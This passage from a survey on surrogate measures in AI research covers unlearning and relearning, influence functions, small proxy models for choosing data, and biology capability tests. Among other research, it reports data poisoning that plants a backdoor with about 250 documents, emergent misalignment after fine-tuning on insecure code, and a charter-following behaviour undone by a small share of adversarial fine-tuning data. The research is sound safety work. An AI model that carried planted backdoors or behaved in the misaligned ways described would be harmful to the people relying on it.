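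The choice of filter can greatly change the reference. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. When they instead removed individual medical tokens wherever they appeared, it matched an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

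How much faster an RMU-treated model relearned depended on which filtered model it was compared with. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much further training as the RMU-treated model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. A linear probe showed that even the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, so a model can evidently recognize a subject without knowing much about it.

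A model can also resist relearning more than the reference does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to suppress the model's medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the model with filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining raised the number of tokens it needed by only 47%.

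This extra resistance helps a developer who wants to keep a dangerous skill out of a public model. But if the goal is for the model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, the resistance makes it differ from the reference, because the suppressed documents have influenced the model in a new way.

The filtered model in *DETER* caught up after about 100,000 tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning through 300 million. The papers used different models and subjects, but they also defined relearning differently. A model can probably improve quickly at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common phrases, but it has to learn the facts to answer difficult factual questions.

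### What relearning speed stands for

Relearning speed is itself a surrogate. When the goal is to remove data, it stands in for how much the data still influences the weights. When the goal is to suppress an ability, it stands in for the effort that someone with access to the weights would need to restore it.

Relearning speed can mislead in both directions as a surrogate for remaining influence. A model that knows Spanish will learn Portuguese quickly even if it has never seen any. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) therefore subtract the recovery score of a matching retrained model from that of the unlearned model. In their tests on image classifiers, several unlearning methods left the forgotten class recoverable, but only some left it more recoverable than retraining did. The excess is better evidence of leftover influence than the raw score, but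 calculating it again requires a retrained model.

Slow relearning can come from damage that makes a model harder to train. This is a greater concern when developers choose methods because they slow relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes a long delay its goal and mixes random noise into the weights as part of its method. The noise may destroy the unwanted knowledge, but a longer delay alone does not prove that it has.

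Other researchers have proposed moving an unlearned model's weights as far as possible from the original ones, but random damage can move weights as far as careful removal does. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that distance predicts resistance to relearning less reliably than a measure of whether the changes fall on weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for everything else.

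Relearning speed is a better surrogate for the effort needed to restore a dangerous ability, because someone misusing a public model could train it in much the same way as the tester. However, the test uses harmless material, such as Korean or medicine, and stops after a fixed amount of training. Fast recovery of a dangerous ability is therefore strong evidence that a safeguard is weak, but slow recovery shows only that the training methods tried were slow. Failure to recover does not prove removal either, since three of the ten retrained image classifiers failed to reach 90% accuracy on the missing class although nothing had been removed from them.

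## Influence estimates in place of leave-one-out retraining

Unlearning starts from a known set of data, but developers often don't know which training documents caused a behavior, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. The ideal reference for measuring one document's influence is leave-one-out retraining, in which developers remove the document, train again and compare the two models. Checking a million documents this way would require a million retrained models.

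Influence functions are the usual surrogate for leave-one-out retraining. They use calculations on a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing any training example. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. Researchers use them to find mislabeled or poisoned data and to choose data for fine-tuning. The estimates might also help decide how much a company owes the people whose work it used to train its model.

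### The influence formula

The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts an example z. Training on N examples looks for the weights that minimize the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ), summed over all N examples

We can remove one example z gradually by subtracting ε × L(z, θ) from this average and increasing ε from 0 to 1/N, where z's term disappears. The best weights shift as ε grows. An influence function estimate uses the rate of this shift at ε = 0 and treats it as constant up to 1/N.

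The rate depends on a gradient and a Hessian. The gradient ∇L(z) is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases. The Hessian H is a table with a row and a column for every weight. It records how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights move, in other words how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the best weights the gradient is zero, so for any ε

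∇J(θ) − ε × ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H × (rate of shift) = ∇L(z). The rate of shift is therefore H⁻¹ × ∇L(z), and setting ε to 1/N gives

change in weights after removing z ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

To get the effect on a test question q, multiply by the gradient of the loss on q:

change in loss on q ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

A positive result means the model would do worse on q without z. Some papers have the opposite sign because they upweight z instead of removing it, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) do in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. The inverse Hessian determines how far the model's parameters move. They move far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because the other examples barely constrain them there.

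For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which it predicts for every input. Its loss is half the squared error, and its training data are 1, 2 and 6, so the best weight is their mean, 3. For the example 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 6 would change the weight by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining without 6 would actually give 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The formula underestimates the change because 6 is one of only three examples. With 1,000 examples, the predicted change would be only 0.1% too small.

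### Assumptions that large networks break

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training has found it. Neural networks usually have many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and retraining from scratch may end at a different one. In some directions the loss doesn't curve at all, so H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes. The formula also uses only the final weights, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of fine-tuning data, according to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024).

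The calculation is also too large. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of a single example takes up 16 gigabytes (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). The Hessian would have 8 billion times as many entries as that gradient.

To fix these problems, researchers typically replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal (called damping) so that it always has an inverse. To save memory, EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature matrix from two smaller matrices. Other methods, such as TRAK and LoGRA, compress the gradients.

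### How the fixes change the question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that these fixes change what the formula estimates. Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving the weights away from their current values. The damped formula therefore approximates the result of taking the finished model and adjusting it to do worse on z, while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. In symbols, the adjusted weights minimize

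average change in predictions on the training data − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × (distance from the current weights)²

Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function, after the Bregman divergence, which they use to measure the change in predictions.

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" splits the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, one from the linear approximation and one from approximating a matrix inverse. The other three arise because influence estimates measure something different from retraining. The formula starts from the finished model instead of random weights, penalizes movement away from that model, and leaves out changes that further training would cause even if no example were removed. In every neural network the paper tested, these three differences accounted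 for most of the gap.

They also removed random examples from the training sets of handwritten-digit classifiers and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
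| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

In this test, influence estimates were useless for predicting the result of training from scratch. But they closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression, a simple model that satisfies their assumptions.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". They argue that this question is often good enough, for example for finding mislabeled examples. It may even be better in one respect, since retraining a half-trained model mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. But it is the wrong question for a court that wants to know what a model would be like if it had never been trained on a particular novel.

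### The linear datamodeling score

A single training example usually has a tiny effect, so most researchers test influence estimates on groups of examples. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a new model on each, and record each model's output on a test question. They then predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test questions.

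Suppose there are four training examples, and an influence method gives them scores of 5 (A), 3 (B), 1 (C) and −2 (D), where a higher score means that the example does more to raise the model's output on some question. Researchers train a model on each of four pairs:

| Training data | Sum of scores | Actual output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
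| B and C | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| A and D | 3 | 1.6 | 3 | 2 |
| C and D | −1 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. The rank correlation is

LDS = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

Multiplying every score by 100 would leave the LDS at 0.8, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still be far off about how much a removal would matter. The LDS can also miss errors about single examples. If the scores were 1 for A, 7 for B, −3 for C and 2 for D, all four sums would be the same as before. The two sets of scores differ on which example matters most and on whether C and D help or harm, but they have the same LDS. These exact ties disappear with hundreds of random subsets, but any one example still makes up only a small part of each sum, so the LDS can still miss an error in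 its score.

In the terms used for drug trials, the LDS measures a kind of trial-level surrogacy, treating each training subset as an intervention. AI researchers have an advantage here over clinical researchers, since Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough, and small models take little compute to train. They also report that fitting influence scores directly to the outputs of retrained models gives nearly ideal scores, but this can take tens of thousands of models, or even hundreds of thousands.

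Most practical methods have an LDS far below 1. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared several in *LoRIF*, using GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC scored 0.39 but took 20 hours to process 487 test passages. Their own method, LoRIF, heavily compresses gradients and scored 0.34 in under five minutes once it had processed the training data. LoGRA scored 0.31. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature scored 0.06, and looking for training texts that the model represents similarly scored 0.01.

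For larger models, researchers replace even the LDS with checks that take less compute. On models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, Li and colleagues used the "tail-patch" score, which measures whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples makes the model's answer more likely. This tests the effect of adding data to a finished model, not of leaving it out of training. Heo and colleagues compared their compressed scores with uncompressed EK-FAC scores on models of up to 32 billion parameters. That comparison can show that compression changes the scores little, but not that the uncompressed scores were right.

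### Random variation in the retrained model

As with unlearning, the reference is a distribution of possible models. The difference between one model trained with a document and one trained without it therefore comes partly from random starting weights and data order.

Suppose removing a document raises the loss on some question by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 50 independent runs that include the document and 50 that omit it, the standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/50) = 0.01, as large as the effect. Researchers would need about 200 runs of each kind to make the effect twice its standard error. They can reduce the noise by pairing runs of the two kinds that share starting weights and data order.

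Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the problem as a sum:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

A better method can shrink the first term, but the second, the noise from retraining, is the same for every method. This noise may explain some of the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found, because they retrained only once for each removed example.

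The estimates also vary between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from several popular methods, including influence functions and TRAK, changed when only the order of the training data changed. A developer who uses these scores to pick out "harmful" examples might pick different ones after another run.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how removing a training example changes the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs, including the average and the spread. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another had only a modest effect on the average but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A developer who looked only at averages would have overlooked the second point, although a model that is occasionally terrible may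 matter more for safety than one that is slightly worse. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate these changes after long training even when a network has no single best set of weights. This may explain why influence functions work as well as they do.

### A leave-one-out test with 2,550 training runs

Li and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test that averages out much of the noise. They took 1,024 text sequences and picked 50 at random before calculating any influence scores. They then trained GPT-2 small once on all the sequences and 50 more times, leaving out a different one of the 50 each time. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting weights and data order. They averaged both the measured effects and the influence scores over the seeds.

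The rank correlation between scores and measured effects across the 50 removals, calculated for each of 487 test passages and then averaged, was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. If both quantities follow roughly normal distributions, a correlation of 0.40 means the scores put two randomly chosen removals in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These correlations are much better than the near-zero results for image classifiers trained from scratch, but they are still a weak basis for attributing a model's behavior to a particular document.

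The 95% confidence intervals are narrow (0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF), but they account only for the choice of test passages. A different 50 sequences might have given a noticeably different result. Each sequence was also about 0.1% of the data. One document is a far smaller share of pretraining data, so its effect would be harder to separate from chance.

The scores did better with large groups. In a second experiment on 232,585 blocks of text, Li and colleagues removed the 1% of blocks that LoRIF ranked as most helpful for a given test passage. Perplexity on that passage, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose by 2.87. Removing the lowest-ranked 1% reduced perplexity by 0.68. Both removals cut training by the same amount, so the difference must come from which blocks were missing. However, this experiment covered only ten test passages.

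### Removing a grammatical construction or a fact

A developer who wants to know where a behavior came from may care more about whether the top-ranked documents are the right ones than about the order of the scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They removed every sentence they could find with a particular property from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on the full data had learned the property, the removed sentences were presumably the source. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

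One property was the use of words like "anymore", which normally need a negative. In standard English, "I'm not playing anymore" is grammatical, but "I'm playing anymore" is not. The largest model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs. When trained without the relevant sentences, it did so in 54%, close to chance. So the model had learned the rule mostly from those sentences, yet at best they made up about half of the ten examples ranked most influential.

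Results for the other properties varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 100%. For these results, the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. Ranking by the correct version alone worked much less well for reflexives and for words like "anymore", but a developer investigating a real chatbot often has no matched pair of correct and incorrect versions.

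Facts were even harder. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Among facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the model's accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Even for the 261 facts the model no longer got right, at most 26% of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both halves. With K-FAC, a simpler method related to EK-FAC, about two-thirds of the top ten mentioned only one.

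A top-ranked sentence from outside the removed set may still be influential. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a parallel study in which removing influential sentences of this indirect kind reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Their own retraining confirms that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but they did not retrain without the sentences that the scores selected, and they used only one random seed for each model.

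Influence estimates miss a larger share of the relevant documents when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. When a single document taught each fact, TRAK found it about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's rate to almost zero.

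Yu and colleagues trace the failure to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging their scores with all the others hides their influence. The usual loss also gives almost no gradient for tokens the model already predicts confidently, including those in facts it has learned well. When they changed the loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, one simple method went from finding 1% of the right documents to finding all of them. The new loss also improved results in a separate test that involved retraining.

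Repetition in the training data also causes a problem with leave-one-out retraining itself, which more accurate influence estimates would not fix. If 50 documents teach the same fact, a model retrained without one of them will still learn it from the other 49. Leave-one-out retraining would then correctly give each document an effect close to zero, although removing all 50 would prevent the model from learning the fact. For a developer looking for the source of a behavior, the effect of removing the whole group is often a better reference.

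### MAGIC and the cost of exact influence

The most accurate estimates come from following the training run itself. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, fixes the random seed and the data order, then estimates how that particular run would have turned out with different data. This removes the variance between runs, so in principle a method can predict the result perfectly.

MAGIC then works backward through training. It starts with how the model's final weights affect the loss on a test question, reloads the model's state before the last training step, and calculates how that step passed on the effect of each example. It repeats this for every earlier step and adds up the contributions. The total is the exact rate at which the loss would change as an example's weight in training changes. The method doesn't invert a Hessian or require training to have reached a minimum.

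When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it had an LDS of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. It also predicted the size of the changes, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions were less accurate when 20% of the data was removed, because the method still uses a linear approximation, in which the effects of removing individual examples add up.

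MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute per test question as training the model. The 487 passages in the LoRIF study would take as much compute as roughly 1,500 to 2,400 training runs. Each MAGIC calculation gives the effect of every training example on one question. Retraining the model after a removal shows how that removal affects every question. MAGIC is therefore most useful for a single important question and a large training set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on it to handle many questions at once.

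MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data must not change the result erratically. Ordinary training often isn't smooth at first. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and start the calculation from there, but the scores then exclude everything the model learned before that point.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, November 2026) tested MAGIC on longer runs, with much less encouraging results. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in MAGIC's backward calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.4% over that many steps multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and 45% of the scores ended up too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth gave usable numbers, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which the researchers could not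 distinguish from chance with 12 subsets per seed. Over stretches of 100 steps, MAGIC again worked well, with an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99.

Even accurate scores applied only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks of text barely correlated with the original ones (−0.01 to 0.09). A developer can therefore learn which blocks mattered in the run that produced a model, but can't assume the same blocks would matter in the next version.

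Patterns across whole types of data did carry over from run to run. Worked arithmetic examples and simple facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" were more than twice as common among the extreme scores as in the training data. They were about equally common at the helpful and harmful ends, so the scores showed which types of data the model was sensitive to but not whether it needed them. The researchers had to retrain the model to find that out. Without the worked examples, it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. Without the simple facts, it still solved 126.

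## Small training runs in place of full-scale ones

The arithmetic experiment was possible because the models were small enough to retrain. Developers of much larger systems must choose a data recipe before training begins, deciding which texts to include, how strictly to filter them and how to mix them. The ideal reference would be a full-size model trained on each recipe, but developers can rarely afford more than one. Instead, they train a small proxy model on each recipe and use the recipe that produces the best proxy for the full-scale run.

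The decision a developer faces determines what must carry over from the small models to the full-size one. To pick the best of several recipes, the developer needs only the ranking to stay the same. Filtering out virology papers may reduce what a model knows at both sizes, but to decide whether the filtering makes the full-size model safe to release, the developer has to know how large the reduction is at that size.

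### A comparison of 23 data recipes

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rankings of data recipes carry over from small proxy models to larger ones. The 23 recipes included different mixtures of sources, widely used web collections, and several levels of quality filtering and removal of repeated text. The proxies had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the larger models had 774 million and 1 billion. The study required more than 20,000 training runs, partly because the researchers searched for the best training settings for each large model on each recipe.

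That search matches practice at AI companies, where one team often chooses the data and another then tunes the training for it. Training every proxy with identical settings shows only which recipe is best at those settings, and a different one may be best after tuning.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was the setting that mattered most. At ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the tuned 774-million-parameter model was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three types of proxy. The correlation between a 125-million-parameter proxy and the 1-billion-parameter model rose above 0.95 when the proxy's learning rate was at least 30 times lower than usual. At ordinary rates, a developer who tried only the proxies' top few recipes at full scale could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than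 the best recipe's.

Like the linear datamodeling score, this correlation is a form of trial-level surrogacy that depends only on order. A proxy with such a low learning rate learns too slowly to become a useful model, so it can help rank recipes but probably can't show how a finished model would behave.

### How the learning rate reverses a ranking

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single training step:

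change in validation loss ≈ −η × a + (η²/2) × b

Validation loss is the loss on text set aside for testing, and η is the learning rate. The first-order term contains the alignment a, which is large if a step that improves predictions on the training data also improves them on the test text. The second-order term contains the curvature b, which is calculated from the Hessian and measures how quickly that benefit wears off as the step gets longer. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but quarters the second, so at very low rates only alignment matters.

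In an invented example, recipe A has an alignment of 2 and a curvature of 20, while recipe B has an alignment of 1.8 and a curvature of 12. The table shows how much one step reduces the loss.

| Learning rate | Recipe A | Recipe B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0190 | 0.0174 | A |
| 0.04 | 0.0640 | 0.0624 | A |
| 0.06 | 0.0840 | 0.0864 | B |
| Best for each recipe (0.10 for A, 0.15 for B) | 0.1000 | 0.1350 | B |

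Raising the learning rate from 0.04 to 0.06 reverses the ranking. The last row shows that B is better once each recipe has its own best rate, so the very low rate picked the wrong recipe. The formula explains why rankings reverse, but it doesn't guarantee that a low rate will find the recipe that is best after tuning. Wang and colleagues rely on experiments to show that it will, along with a proof for random-feature models, a simple kind of network in which training changes only the last layer. The proof shows that if such a model is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as in an infinitely wide model.

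Direct measurements also support the explanation. The researchers added up the alignment over a proxy's first 2,000 steps. Even at higher learning rates, this sum correlated at about 0.88 with the results of the tuned large models, while the correlation for the proxy's loss fell below 0.4.

Reversals also occurred with real data. One comparison was between DCLM, a large collection of web text, and a version with stricter removal of repeated passages. A 125-million-parameter model did better on the original at one learning rate and better on the stricter version at a slightly higher one. In another case, a mixture of 70% higher-quality and 30% lower-quality text looked best at a learning rate of 0.003, but after tuning it was more than 0.05 worse than an even mixture. These models already had 1 billion parameters, so a larger proxy would not by itself have prevented the mistake.

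### Agreement between models of 57 and 760 million parameters

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, got more reassuring results without very low learning rates. They trained models on ten datasets, six of them from single sources such as Wikipedia, and measured their losses on six sets of test text. The losses of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters mostly rose and fell together, although the smaller models used 1/175 as much computation.

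The agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, especially for 40-million-parameter proxies. Averages also hid some differences on individual questions. The small and large models responded similarly to changes in training data on most examples from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but less consistently on SQuAD examples.

The two studies differ partly because a Wikipedia-only dataset is easier to tell apart from the other datasets than several versions of the same web collection are from each other. Wang and colleagues also compared their proxies with large models they had tuned separately for each recipe, whose results are harder to predict.

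The small models' losses were informative even on tests where their answers were no better than guessing. Loss can fall as the right answer becomes slightly more probable, long before the model would choose it. However, loss on generic text predicts performance on specific tasks poorly, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model was noisy and tended to fall with more training, while larger models improved steadily. The researchers instead measured how well small models predicted worked solutions from a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was most confident about. With proxies of under 100 million parameters, this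 score correctly identified which of two datasets was better for a 1.2-billion-parameter model in 80.8% of the pairs among 25 datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is for two easier benchmarks, because even the larger model was too small for the hard mathematics problems.

The ranking of training choices by loss can still reverse between model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on the same text many times. A 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24, but an 80-million-parameter model did better with 24. Larger models may overfit repeated text sooner. Wang and colleagues' experiments do not cover this case, because their models saw each text only once. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests another possible reversal, in which quality filters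 that help small training runs eventually do worse than no filter as computation grows.

### Safety interventions that small models underrate

These studies of training data measured loss and ordinary benchmarks, mostly in models with up to about 1 billion parameters. A safety behavior may appear only in larger models, in which case a small model will show no effect whether or not the intervention works.

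*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. Alignment midtraining means training a model, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents about how an AI should behave. In this experiment, the documents described AI dispatchers that assign each trading run to one of several competing crews, following a charter that shares the work fairly. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, and tested it on cases in which it was not.

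A 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 65% of these cases, compared with 22% for a control model trained on unrelated documents. With the same number of tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model followed it in 12%, compared with 9% for its control. The smaller model could follow the charter, since it did so 94% of the time after fine-tuning on direct demonstrations. But a developer who tested midtraining only at this size would have concluded that it had no effect.

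The same developer would also have missed the method's main weakness. When the researchers changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favor the cheapest crew, the 12-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 65% to 9%. In a model with about 110 billion parameters, which had trained on more documents about the charter, it fell from 90% to 13%. The larger models all showed this weakness, but the smallest couldn't, because the method hadn't worked on it in the first place. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

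The benefit of an intervention can also grow with scale. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. They compared adding the reflections from the start with adding them only near the end, testing the models on moral dilemmas in which one option was risky, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. Starting early reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points more than starting late for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points more for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

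On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, adding the reflections late worked as well as adding them early, or slightly better, at both scales. A small experiment would therefore have been a good guide to timing for jailbreaks, but would have greatly understated the advantage of starting early for the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues changed the model size and the amount of data together, so their results cannot show which change caused the difference between scales. Two scales are also too few to predict what would happen in a leading model.

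### Harms that appear only in large models

A small model can also give false reassurance. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it express harmful intentions on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became more misaligned than their secure-code copies in each of two runs. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 when the study included GPT-4o, and 0.90 with medical training data.

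Size does not explain everything, because three other models, including one with only 30 billion parameters, showed the effect in one run but not the other. Still, a safety team that tested only small models could easily have concluded that the training data was harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein also discuss an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger ones seemed, if anything, less misaligned. That trend was not statistically significant, but extrapolating it to the largest models would have given the wrong answer.

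A developer cannot test a remedy on a model that never develops the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping fine-tuning early avoided emergent misalignment while preserving an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. They could show this only with models that became misaligned when training continued.

### What carried over

Removing knowledge from the training data has given more consistent results across model sizes. In Rathi and Radford's medical filtering experiments, removing tokens worked better than removing whole documents at every size. But both methods became more effective as the models grew, so results from the smaller models understated the effect in larger ones. The researchers could track this trend only by measuring loss on medical papers, because the smaller models did too poorly on medical questions to show whether filtering had any effect.

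*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar trend for a method that confines unwanted knowledge to one part of a network during training and then deletes that part. As models grew, less of the knowledge leaked into the rest of the network.

Sometimes a result from small training runs holds at full scale only if it is expressed in the right units. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) examined how many malicious documents an attacker must add to the pretraining data to give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes its output useless. About 250 documents were enough for every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. A developer who assumed that the smallest model's percentage also applied to the largest would have estimated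 about 5,500 documents, 22 times the number that was enough.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that safety interventions found in small models transfer reliably to much larger ones. Its main evidence concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. In one study it describes, vectors learned on a small model and translated for a larger one usually performed within 5 to 10% of vectors learned on the larger model. The translated vectors worked for seven behaviors, including refusals and backdoors.

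However, this is an easier kind of transfer, because a developer can try a steering vector on the finished large model and discard it if it fails. But testing a change to pretraining data at full size requires the training run that the small models were meant to replace.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) concludes that experiments on proxy models cannot by themselves establish whether their results hold at larger scales, so researchers have to check with additional training runs at those scales. For a safety intervention, the models in those runs must be large enough to show the behavior it targets. Even a 120-billion-parameter model was not large enough to show emergent misalignment from insecure code.

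## Biology tests in place of laboratory trials

Even with a finished full-size model, a developer can't ethically run a trial to see whether it helps novices build a biological weapon. Such a trial would measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Developers use safer tests instead, some of which resemble the real outcome much more closely than others.

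| Test | Who does the work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model alone | Using the knowledge to solve a practical problem |
| Troubleshooting questions | The model alone | Whether a novice would know what to ask |
| Computer-based tasks | Novices, with and without AI | Physical work |
| Harmless laboratory work | Novices, with and without AI | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and the dangerous steps themselves |
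| Real misuse | No one may test this | – |

Researchers can check each surrogate against the next one down, except that they can't compare harmless laboratory work with real misuse. Two studies published in February 2026 let researchers compare computer-based tasks with laboratory work.

### Questions for the model alone

WMDP consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory practice because it asks how to troubleshoot experiments. The leading model answered 43.8% of its questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly within their own areas, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

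However, experts wrote these questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed must notice what went wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense.

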